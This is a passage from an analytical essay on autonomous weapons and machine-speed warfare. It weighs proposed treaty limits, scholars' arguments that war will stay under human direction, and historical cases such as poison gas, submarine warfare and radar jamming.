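The case of the two swarms is closest to what Shanahan forecast, and whether the ban covers it depends on what "unpredictable" means. The ICRC holds that a user must understand how a weapon will react to enemy deception and countermeasures. That would be hard in a fight between machines, as the institute's post explains, because the enemy may also be able to predict what the weapon will do and exploit it, which gives each side a reason to make its weapons less predictable. If read strictly, the ban would therefore rule out most battles between swarms.

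A government could read the ban more loosely. The draft that states were discussing in August 2026 would prohibit weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law of war requires. Users may be able to do that without predicting a weapon's every move. A warship's crew, for example, may not know which of ten missiles its guns will fire at first, but it can know that the guns will fire only at incoming missiles within range. Two swarms fighting over empty sea might act just as unpredictably without endangering civilians. A government could argue that such a battle was lawful however fast it ran.

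The rule on supervision doesn't close this gap, because it requires supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible", and supervision isn't feasible when people can't keep up. The ICRC argues that an army may have to choose a slower weapon if that would let a person step in to protect civilians, but a captain with 30 seconds to stop a missile may have no slower weapon that works.

The proposals largely do not cover electronic and cyber warfare. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by their use of force against a target, and the institute's post treats cyberweapons as a separate issue. Yet in 2016 Work gave electronic and cyber warfare as his two examples of fighting in which the United States would delegate authority to machines.

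A ban on targeting people could lead to more fighting between machines. According to the institute's post, armies may replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones if weapons that attack crewed vehicles work well. But the ban would also make delegation less valuable in a land war, where many targets are soldiers on foot. A risk-tolerant state that could use its autonomous drones only against equipment might gain too little to outweigh the accidents it expects, so it might not be the first to delegate.

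Such rules would therefore confine algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare more than prevent it. They would restrain it most around towns and infantry, and least at sea, in missile defence and in jamming. Stop Killer Robots has called the pursuit of a tempo "beyond human cognition" extremely dangerous, but its main treaty demands include no explicit limit on speed. A strict test of meaningful human control might limit speed in practice, if states agreed to one.

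States have not agreed even on the narrower points. The August draft contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add both. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Anews reported that in November the members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

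### If a rival cheats

The main objection is that the law would weaken the most cautious states, which would keep the rules while others cheated or never signed. The ICRC concedes that a similar problem has hampered efforts to eliminate anti-personnel mines, because military powers are reluctant to renounce them before their potential adversaries do. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over Russian threats. Autonomy is also easier to hide than a minefield. Altmann and Sauer accept that it may amount to a checkbox on a screen, though they suggest recording devices that could expose illegal attacks afterwards.

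In its post, the institute dismisses a version of this objection as a straw man. It argues that nobody serious wants one country to give up autonomous weapons while others build them, because a treaty binds all its parties. The institute also finds it ironic that the United States largely forbids itself such weapons but opposes a treaty that would forbid them to others. This overstates the limits in US policy, which permits delegation under certain conditions. The treaty argument also answers only the fear of disarming alone, since a state that has signed can still cheat.

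Jones has a better reply, that an imperfect treaty can still do good. Jones considers the Biological Weapons Convention a net benefit even though it has no enforcement mechanism. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) adds that states agreed on that convention and on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, so rivalry need not prevent agreement. But the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which is what the objectors fear.

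The worked example gives a rough idea of how strong a treaty would have to be. To deter the risk-tolerant state, the penalty for cheating, such as sanctions or lost allies, must exceed the net 5 that state gains by delegating first. If a major war doubles the stakes but not the harm from accidents, the penalty must exceed 15, at a time when a government fighting for survival may care least about sanctions.

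With the original stakes, two cautious states need much less from a treaty. It only has to keep each state from wrongly believing that the other has delegated.

Cheating is also less dangerous under a narrow treaty. A state that obeyed a ban on targeting people would still have its missile defences, tank-hunting drones and jamming software. A rival that broke the ban would gain an advantage mainly against soldiers on foot, though that could still be serious in a land war. A treaty that also banned machine-speed fighting between swarms would expose the states that obeyed it to much greater losses if a rival cheated. States would therefore find it hardest to accept the limit that would do most to prevent algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare.

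## The case that war will stay under human direction

Robert Work and the advocates of a treaty both expect that machines will be able to fight a war and that armies will use them unless something prevents it. Three scholars doubt this, and their arguments don't depend on one another. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks AI is poorly suited to war. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, thinks armies and leaders have their own reasons to keep control. James Johnson, who studies AI and military strategy, thinks the armies pursuing speed have misread the theory they are relying on.

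### Cheap predictions and hard judgments

Lindsay developed his argument with the economist Avi Goldfarb. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as working out from a blurred image that a vehicle is probably a tank. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In an example Lindsay uses elsewhere, software can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

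Machine learning makes prediction easier, which should raise demand for the good data and sound judgment needed alongside it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

Suppose a drone's software estimates a 90% chance that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a 10% chance that it is a farmer's truck. If the army considers hitting the truck five times as bad as destroying the tank is good, the expected benefit of 0.9 exceeds the expected harm of 0.5, and the attack is worth making. If it considers hitting the truck twenty times as bad, the expected harm rises to 2 and the attack is a mistake. Better image recognition would change the percentages, but it can't determine how much weight to give the harm. A government has to decide that, and it may want a different weight near a village or in the week before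 peace talks.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that automation can follow where people can specify their judgment in advance, for example before a drone takes off. One senior officer's decision can then govern thousands of attacks. Their theory sorts military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is. Machines do well at logistics, where data is plentiful and the goals are clear, while people do better at strategy, where data is scarce and the goals are in dispute. Weapons are a problem when the goal is clear but the data is poor, a combination Goldfarb and Lindsay label "automation risk". A machine ordered to destroy tanks will also destroy some things it has misidentified as tanks.

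In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that war will supply little of what AI needs. Commercial AI developed within stable institutions. An online advertiser has many similar transactions to learn from, common technical standards and courts that enforce contracts. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy lies. Lindsay works through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks suited to machine learning. He finds that war complicates all of them, though armies tolerate error more readily than most organisations. One condition is that the task should not change quickly, and AI will undermine that condition if it speeds up war, as its advocates expect.

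His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its panel on computing because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, the enemy could change them on the day of an attack, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam drove trucks with debugging notes on the walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

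An intelligent enemy will also try to change the problem the software has to solve. It can corrupt the data, invent tactics the software has not been trained to recognise, or place its forces where attacking them would cause a scandal. A side that wins the battle between machines may still not win the war. Wars partly test how much each side is willing to suffer, and Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that fighting with robots reveals almost nothing about that. An enemy losing to robots might attack civilians instead, and Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tended to do this more often.

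The first day of the 2026 Iran war illustrates the trouble with data. US forces, with help from AI, struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure quoted in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. One strike hit an elementary school and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* blames intelligence that was probably out of date and missed how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard compound. This fits Lindsay's view of data but is less encouraging about human judgment, because people had reviewed satellite images and intelligence before validating the strike.

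Lindsay wrote in 2023 that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". AI has improved a great deal since then. Another of the eight conditions was that a task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on broad background knowledge, but AI models now handle many tasks that do. In Ukraine, AI guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to roughly 70–80%, according to Bondar's research for CSIS, as summarised in AI World's *Military AI and governance* (2026). At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. A long war also weakens Parnas's objection, because engineers can correct the software between one week's attacks and the next.

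The Ukrainian gains, however, are at level 1, and the software takes over only for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. More capable AI will still need information about what the enemy's newest decoy looks like. Even if a machine could reason very well about war aims, a government would still have to adopt its conclusions.

Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest at level 4, where goals are disputed and there are few past cases. It also counts against level 3 on land, where both sides keep changing their tactics. It hardly affects terminal guidance or a warship's missile defence, where the goal is clear and an object approaching the ship at a kilometre a second is unlikely to be friendly. Lindsay accepts that many weapons already have fully automated modes, but he calls an autonomous robot army perhaps "simply impossible".

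At level 2 he gives armies a reason to expect mistakes, but a commander can know that some of the drones will hit the wrong vehicles and launch them anyway.

### Armies want weapons that work

A commander might hesitate to use AI weapons because, as Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, "militaries want their systems to work", and a weapon with serious safety flaws doesn't work. Modern armed forces test weapons before they field them, and AI is hard to validate fully, which is a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Armies also like to control their weapons, especially those that could cause mass destruction.

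Political leaders also have a motive to keep war under human direction. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said that leaders like control more than anything else, partly because they want a way out of a fight they didn't choose. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up that control.

Such caution helps only if armies know how well their weapons work. Horowitz describes three stages in which people come to trust a new technology.

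In the first stage, they trust it more than it deserves. He calls this the automation bias period, after the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment would be better. In the second stage, disappointment or accidents leave people distrustful even as the technology improves. Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft even when drones had identical capabilities. In the third stage, calibration, experience has brought trust into line with performance.

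Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. Suppose 80 of every 100 alerts from a warning system are correct, but its operators believe that 95 are. Because they expect only 5 false alarms, they have little reason to look for the other 15. An army in this stage is using the tool, may have cut the staff who would have caught its errors, and may take risks in a crisis because it trusts the tool's output. An army in the second stage doesn't use the tool and mostly just loses its benefit, though that loss can be serious if the tool would have exposed a false alarm.

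Experiments have found that people can rely too much on automation. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid for a monitoring task. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and only those who knew more judged it accurately.

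Better software won't necessarily end the first stage. In the interview, Horowitz said that nobody relies much on an algorithm that is right half the time, but people find it hard to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten. He also seems to assume that a technology changes slowly enough for people to learn its faults. If an army replaces its software every few months, its operators may know the faults of an old version but not those of the one they are using.

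Horowitz's position contains a tension. An army's wish for weapons that work restrains it only if it can tell whether they work, and it is most likely to misjudge this in the first stage, when it most needs to be cautious.

War weakens this argument further. Horowitz suggests asking what did the job before an AI system, and how well. In peacetime that is usually a trained crew, but in war it may be an exhausted crew or nobody. Suppose 100 drones attack a city, and the defenders have time to approve only 40 shots, of which 90% hit. They stop 36 drones. An automatic system that fires at all 100 and hits 60% stops 60. An army that simply wants its defences to work will choose the less accurate system, unless the misses are likely to kill people on the ground.

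The designers of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor followed this reasoning. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, they meant it to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the US lag in military AI is institutional rather than technological. If so, some of what looks like caution may be slow procurement, which a government can speed up when a war begins. Horowitz himself thinks the Pentagon has been too slow to expand its use of proven AI.

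His 2026 article is about nuclear weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic, and his argument is strongest for these and other level 4 systems. Even so, he expects less caution from a state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. At levels 1 and 2, a failure often destroys only a cheap drone, so an army can learn by losing some. Caution should last longer where a malfunction would kill friendly troops, or civilians whose deaths the government would have to answer for.

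### What Boyd meant by the loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist, described decisions in combat as a loop in which people observe, orient, decide and act. In the popular version of his idea, whoever completes the loop faster wins, and this is a large part of the appeal of automation. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular version leaves out most of what Boyd meant.

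Boyd put orientation at the centre, meaning the picture of the world that people form from their culture, experience and new information. This picture shapes what they notice and which choices occur to them. A commander with the wrong picture gains nothing by acting on it sooner. If the software in the earlier scenario mistakes wooden decoys under the trees for tanks, a faster swarm only wastes its explosives sooner. An officer might wonder why the tanks left no tracks and hold the explosives back.

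Boyd also wrote that higher levels of command work to a slower rhythm, and that the faster rhythm of lower units has to fit within it or the whole force loses cohesion. Leaders at the top also face different kinds of questions. Johnson asks when a state should seek peace instead of escalating, and which interests justify sacrificing soldiers' lives. Answering these within a second has no obvious advantage over answering within a day. Johnson adds that an army can speed up without machines through mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and junior officers decide how to reach them.

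Even if Johnson is right about Boyd, he could be wrong about where armies are going, because armies can buy weapons based on a misreading of Boyd. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, which Johnson criticises, calls for a decision cycle faster than the enemy's. Researchers writing in the Chinese army's newspaper expect AI to automate the loop for commanding autonomous weapons. In their account of the Iran war, Jones and Kinsella (2026) accuse the US military of "privileging speed over deliberation", which suggests that the simple version of the loop still has followers.

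Some fights also leave no time for deeper thought. The captain with 30 seconds to stop a missile has to think beforehand, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode. Even critics who find Boyd's loop nearly useless for strategy make an exception for air combat. So Johnson's argument is weak in the narrow part of level 3 where seconds decide the outcome. It is stronger in a land battle that lasts for days, where speed is one advantage among several, and strongest at level 4.

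Yet Johnson concludes that restricting AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its effects on strategy. A tactical decision can have strategic effects, as the school strike did, and people under stress tend to defer to machines.

### Machines in the battle, people above it

People can direct a war even when much of the fighting is automated. In the interview, Horowitz described uncrewed combat aircraft that fight at machine speed on missions people have given them, and he counted this as human supervision. He said people worry about a US commander letting an algorithm run a large war in the Pacific and match targets with sensors and weapons. That would be level 3 on the largest scale, or level 4 if the algorithm could add another country's territory to the target list.

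"Supervision" is too strong a word for what Horowitz describes if nobody can stop the aircraft in time. His example is close to Scharre's picture of a commander as a coach on the sidelines, but Scharre presents that role as the possible end point of an arms race in speed, while Horowitz presents it as something an army could manage.

Much of the dispute between the first and third positions is therefore about how much of a war is automated, and for how long. A ship's guns may fire by themselves for two minutes before the captain decides what to do next. If swarms fought for a week without commanders intervening, people would still direct the war, but much less of it.

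Humans might also direct less of a war than they suppose. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that commanders could become spectators to "a lethal process they can no longer effectively lead or interrupt". Erskine and Miller (2026) are concerned with AI entering governments' decisions about whether to go to war. A president who reads a machine's assessment and then orders an attack has still made the decision, so this falls short of level 4. But the machine may have selected which facts the president saw, and Johnson asks how much more human agency there is in such a decision than in one a machine makes alone. A state could come to depend on AI in this way without pressure from a rival, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not prevent it, because the software only gives advice.

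## Whether past wars pulled states beyond limits they meant to keep

Work feared that a state would drop its own limit once a rival did. Armies and navies faced that choice several times in the twentieth century, with weapons that had little or nothing to do with software. Some limits broke within months of a war's start, while one held through almost six years of total war in Europe, and the reasons differ enough to make the cases useful to compare.

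### The action-reaction cycle

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on the weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair that became famous:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and more slowly the more it has itself (ax), because arms are a burden to maintain. A standing grievance (g) adds to its arming every year, and g is negative if the country is content. The second country's equation works the same way.

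If ab is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and both sides settle at a steady level. If kl is greater, any steady level is unstable and the arms race can escalate without limit. Suppose each country adds 6 weapons a year for every 10 its rival has, scraps 5 for every 10 of its own, and scraps another 5 out of goodwill. With 40 weapons each, both add 24 and scrap 25, so they slowly disarm. With 60 each, both add 36 and scrap 35, so an arms race begins because of the larger starting stockpiles, even though neither country has a quarrel with the other.

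Richardson thought much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a Florida State University lecture, reproduces the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary that he used to test the equations. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from about £6 million to £50 million. A straight line through his four data points put the threshold for a runaway arms race at about £195 million, so by his reckoning the powers were only £4 million past it in 1909.

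Four points are not many, and Smith adds that spending can grow in this way for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms makers, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Studies of later arms races have found few stable relationships of the kind Richardson described. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the pattern from 1962 until about 1997, but not afterward. Richardson himself said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

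His fatigue term represents the expense of an arms race, which grows as a state adds battleships and troops and eventually slows the race. Letting drones attack without human approval may take only a change of settings, so expense does little to slow it. Accidents and unlawful killings would have to slow it instead, but a government at war may not hear about them promptly, or may not count them.

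Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the best-known statement of the cycle in a speech to newspaper editors on 18 September 1967. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he said that nuclear build-ups on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that even "realistically potential actions" could do so. His example, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), was that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out.

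Planning against potential Soviet actions had led the United States to build a very large nuclear force. According to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, while 400 would have been enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. McNamara defended planning for the worst plausible case, and five years earlier he had told President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement and double it.

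But he used the same speech to announce a limited missile defence, supposedly against China, so he did not treat the cycle as inevitable. The Soviet Union also did not always react as he described. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built up whether the Americans did or not. In 1972, after deliberation, the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

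McNamara's point about potential actions applies more strongly to autonomous weapons, because the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite but cannot see a drone's settings that way.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson believed that runaway arms races could end in war, and political scientists later tried to count how often they do. In 1979 Michael Wallace compared disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not, and found that the first group ended in war far more often. Paul Diehl could not reproduce the result in 1983. Wallace had counted the many pairs of enemies in the world wars as separate cases, and under his measure a build-up by only one side could count as a race. In 1997 Susan Sample applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes between major powers.

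| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found is small enough to be chance, but the one Sample found is not. In her data, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race had preceded it, though nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race still ended without war. Researchers still disagree about whether arms races help cause wars. Two states that expect to fight will both arm and fight, so the arms race may be only a symptom of that expectation.

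In a study of 161 countries over 75 years, *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found that higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the next two or three years. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% fall in that risk ten years later and a 1.8% rise in battle deaths per year. This doesn't contradict Sample's result, because they measured each country's own spending, which can rise without an arms race. The fall in risk came mainly from civil wars.

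The link is even more speculative for military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up the competition by giving states somewhere to test AI weapons. They think the effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the weapons favour attack or defence.

A race to build autonomous weapons might therefore make war somewhat more likely. Whether war makes states use weapons they had meant to hold back is a separate question.

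### Poison gas, from Ypres to Loos

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders and let about 150 tonnes of chlorine drift over the French lines. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, saw the attack mainly as a diversion to hide troop movements to the east. The gas caused panic and opened a gap, but he had no reserves ready to go through it.

The limit Germany crossed was poorly defined. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls the gas attack at Ypres a clear violation of the Hague agreements, but the 1899 declaration prohibited projectiles that spread poisonous gas, and Germany released its gas from cylinders. France had also used irritant gases before Ypres, so Germany could argue that the French had started the use of gas.

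A French military pharmacist identified the chlorine used at Ypres within a day. Within two days French leaders had agreed to retaliate with gas, with hardly any political debate, and the government held that Germany's attack had released France from its own promise. But France had almost no chlorine industry and did not release its first gas cloud until February 1916. It had ordered shells filled with the far deadlier hydrocyanic acid by June 1915, but held them back because they would plainly have broken the 1899 declaration. It fired them at Verdun the following February. The declaration therefore still partly restrained France for some months after Ypres.

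The British cabinet took several meetings to approve retaliation with gas. On 25 September 1915, at Loos, British troops released chlorine from some 5,500 cylinders. The air was so still that some of the gas lingered around their own trenches. Over three days, British gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven. The attack helped two divisions advance but did not break the German line.

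This looks like the mechanism Work described, since a state more willing to take risks went first and its cautious rivals copied it. But Work feared that the cautious side would lose unless it followed, and the Allies could also answer chlorine with gas masks. Britain had crude protection within weeks and sent out 2.5 million improved hoods in June. The British commander, Sir John French, thought protection alone was inadequate and wanted to use gas against the Germans. Britain and France adopted gas without first working out whether it would do them much good. They acted as much out of anger, and a belief that an army must be able to hit back, as out of need.

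Gas didn't win the war as hoped, but once both sides had begun using it, they went on to use vast quantities (NDU Press, 2020). One British inventor calculated that his launcher, if mass-produced, would bring the cost of killing a German down to sixteen shillings. Chemists on each side designed gases to get past the other's masks, and by the armistice gas shells made up about half of the ammunition German artillery fired.

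### Submarines and the duty to stop and check

After the First World War, governments tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was close enough and the weather allowed it. A 1936 protocol repeated the rule, and Germany joined it.

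A submarine captain who obeyed had to surface, signal the ship to stop, and wait. Submarines survive by hiding, and on the surface a single gun could sink one. While it waited, the ship's radio operator could report the submarine's position to the nearest warship or aircraft. The submarine also had no room for a merchant crew.

Britain, with good reason, armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Each measure made the rule more dangerous for submarines to obey and let Germany argue that the ships were no longer civilian. Adolf Hitler at first wanted restraint, partly to avoid bringing in the United States. But on the first day of Britain's war, a German submarine captain sank the liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed cruiser. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios or carried guns, and in August 1940 it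 declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines could sink almost any ship on sight.

The United States had entered the First World War largely because of Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare. Yet on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. He was not responding to a Japanese submarine campaign against merchant ships. The historian Joel Holwitt showed in *"Execute Against Japan"* (2009) that navy officers had planned this campaign before the attack. Japan depended on imported oil, ore and food, and American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost.

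This case gives less reason to hope for restraint than the gas attacks do. On the first day of a war, the United States dropped a rule it had helped to write, because the rule blocked something it badly wanted to do. The American navy behaved much like the cautious state in the earlier worked example, which delegates without waiting for a rival to do so first when the stakes are doubled.

The violations also brought little punishment. The Nuremberg judges found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had broken the rules of submarine warfare. But they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the Americans fought the same way in the Pacific.

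### Why gas stayed in its stockpiles

The same war also produced the best-known case of restraint, by the same governments. *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) reports that none of the main powers used chemical weapons on the battlefields of Europe, in a war that included the intentional bombing of cities. It puts the United States' stockpile at 146,000 tons, twice Germany's and twenty times Japan's.

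Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation for this restraint. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, reports that the Allies kept gas ready but tied its use to the enemy using it first. Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops, neither of whom could respond in kind, but neither country risked using gas against Britain or the United States. Germany had invented a nerve agent, tabun. The Allies had no equivalent, but German experts told Hitler that they probably did. That mistake may have saved many lives, although false beliefs about the enemy usually make a security dilemma worse.

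Gas was also of little use to the winning side. The New Republic argued during the war that mustard gas, which lingers on the ground, would have slowed the advancing Germans. Legro (2000) adds that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began, that early victories made them seem unnecessary, and that raw materials then ran short.

The limited usefulness of gas does less to explain why retreating armies didn't use it, since they had strong reason to poison the ground behind them. It explains least about why the United States didn't use gas in the Pacific in 1945. Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves, and The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* quotes an American general who thought gas "the most promising of all weapons" against them. Japan had little left to retaliate with. Bernstein, in *Poison Gas*, writes that Generals George Marshall and Douglas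 MacArthur both wanted to use gas.

President Roosevelt promised publicly in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and many people thought it a uniquely vile weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its use in war, although the United States had not ratified it. One statistical study attributes the long decline in the use of gas between states to a norm against it. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply to that study, finds problems in the study's data and its treatment of other explanations. Nobody knows whether Roosevelt's promise would have survived heavy American losses on the beaches of Japan, because Japan surrendered before the invasion planned for November 1945.

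Restraint over gas in Europe survived a serious accident. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas, in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen. Doctors suspected for a time that the Germans had dropped it, but commanders had days to find out what had happened, and neither side used gas in response.

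### The Eilat and the automatic gun

On 21 October 1967 two small Egyptian boats near Port Said fired Soviet-made missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, which was more than 20 kilometres away. The missiles steered themselves to the ship using radar in their noses. The ship's crew fired guns at them and missed. The *Eilat* sank, and 47 of its sailors died.

Navies concluded that they needed such missiles and a way to survive them. France developed the Exocet and the United States the Harpoon, and within a decade or so many small navies could threaten a large warship. Israel chose a defence that kept people involved, fitting its boats with jammers and launchers for chaff, a cloud of metal strips that gives false radar echoes. In the war of October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 50 missiles of the type that had sunk the *Eilat* and hit none of the Israeli missile boats.

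Missile designers then made the problem harder by having missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them for longer. A radar 16 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 4 metres only once it is about 25 kilometres away. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has a little over 80 seconds between detection and impact. A short-range gun that can hit the missile only in the last 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to do so.

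No crew can find, track and hit a missile by hand in five seconds. The Soviet AK-630 and the American Phalanx, which the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, link a fast-firing gun directly to radar. In automatic mode the Phalanx searches, decides whether an object is a threat, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. The crew decides when to switch that mode on. (How well such guns perform is a separate matter.)

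The cycle that started with the *Eilat* therefore led navies to delegate, but it didn't break a limit they had meant to keep. No treaty or policy prohibited automatic guns, hardly anyone objected to shooting down a missile, and navies had over a decade, most of it in peacetime, to design and test the guns. The case shows only that defenders automate when an attacker leaves them less time than a person needs to respond, whether or not the attacker is the more reckless side.

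### Radar, jamming and the people who stayed

The contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War moved just as quickly from measure to counter-measure but did not displace people. Britain and Germany each discovered that strips of foil dropped from aircraft could fill a radar screen with false echoes. Each held the foil back for more than a year because the enemy could copy it as soon as they saw the strips on the ground.

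By the summer of 1943 Germany had few bombers left to copy the tactic, and Britain began dropping the radar-jamming strips. On the first night, over Hamburg, it lost 12 of 791 bombers, far fewer than usual. The Germans sent fighter pilots to hunt by eye above the burning cities, then fitted aircraft with a new radar that the strips did not affect. In July 1944 a German crew landed an aircraft carrying that radar in England by mistake, and British engineers soon had a counter to it.

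Each round took weeks or months, and most of the work between rounds was guessing what the enemy had done and inventing a countermeasure. Even during a raid, controllers and pilots had minutes to adapt. The contest kept creating new jobs for people, such as the German speakers the British put on the radio to give enemy pilots false orders.

This is limited evidence, since no machine of 1943 could have taken over those jobs. The British did use machines when seconds were short and a machine could do part of the work. In the summer of 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, which flew too fast and too low for gunners to aim at well. Britain brought in American radar that tracked a target automatically, an electrical computer that aimed the guns, and shells that exploded when they detected a target nearby. In six weeks, the share of bombs within range that the guns shot down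 rose from about a sixth to about three-quarters.

Electronic warfare is now moving from the first pattern towards the second. The Pentagon's research programmes aimed for software that could work out a new jamming signal during a flight. If software can do that, a round of countermeasures that took months in 1943 takes seconds, and the engineers who used to work out each response between rounds can only prepare beforehand.

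### Where autonomous weapons fit

Military value alone does not explain which limits states dropped. The United States dropped its rule against unrestricted submarine warfare at once because the military value was high, but Germany used gas at Ypres even though it gained little. Germany's decision depended on the retaliation it expected. In 1915 it had by far the strongest chemical industry in Europe and little fear that its enemies would quickly respond with gas of their own. By 1940, however, every major power knew that the enemy could gas its cities.

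Most autonomous weapons don't carry a threat of that kind. If one side lets its drones hunt tanks without human approval, the other can do the same, which is unpleasant but not terrifying. A fear closer to that of 1940 might keep states from using swarms that hunt people in cities, or from launching automated attacks on nuclear forces.

Retaliation also deters only if the victim knows that the other side broke the limit. A pharmacist could identify chlorine in a day, but an enemy can't tell from a burnt-out tank whether a person approved the shot. A state could break a rule on human approval for months before its enemy was sure, or suffer retaliation for a violation it had not committed.

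The wording of a limit can also affect whether it holds. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" held because it was simple, whereas any agreement to use only some gas would have raised endless questions about how much, where and against whom. The submarine rule raised many such questions, including whether a ship with one old gun was a warship and whether a radio call counted as resistance. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to similar disputes. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is closer to "no gas", though less clear-cut, because the same drone can often hunt either vehicles or soldiers.

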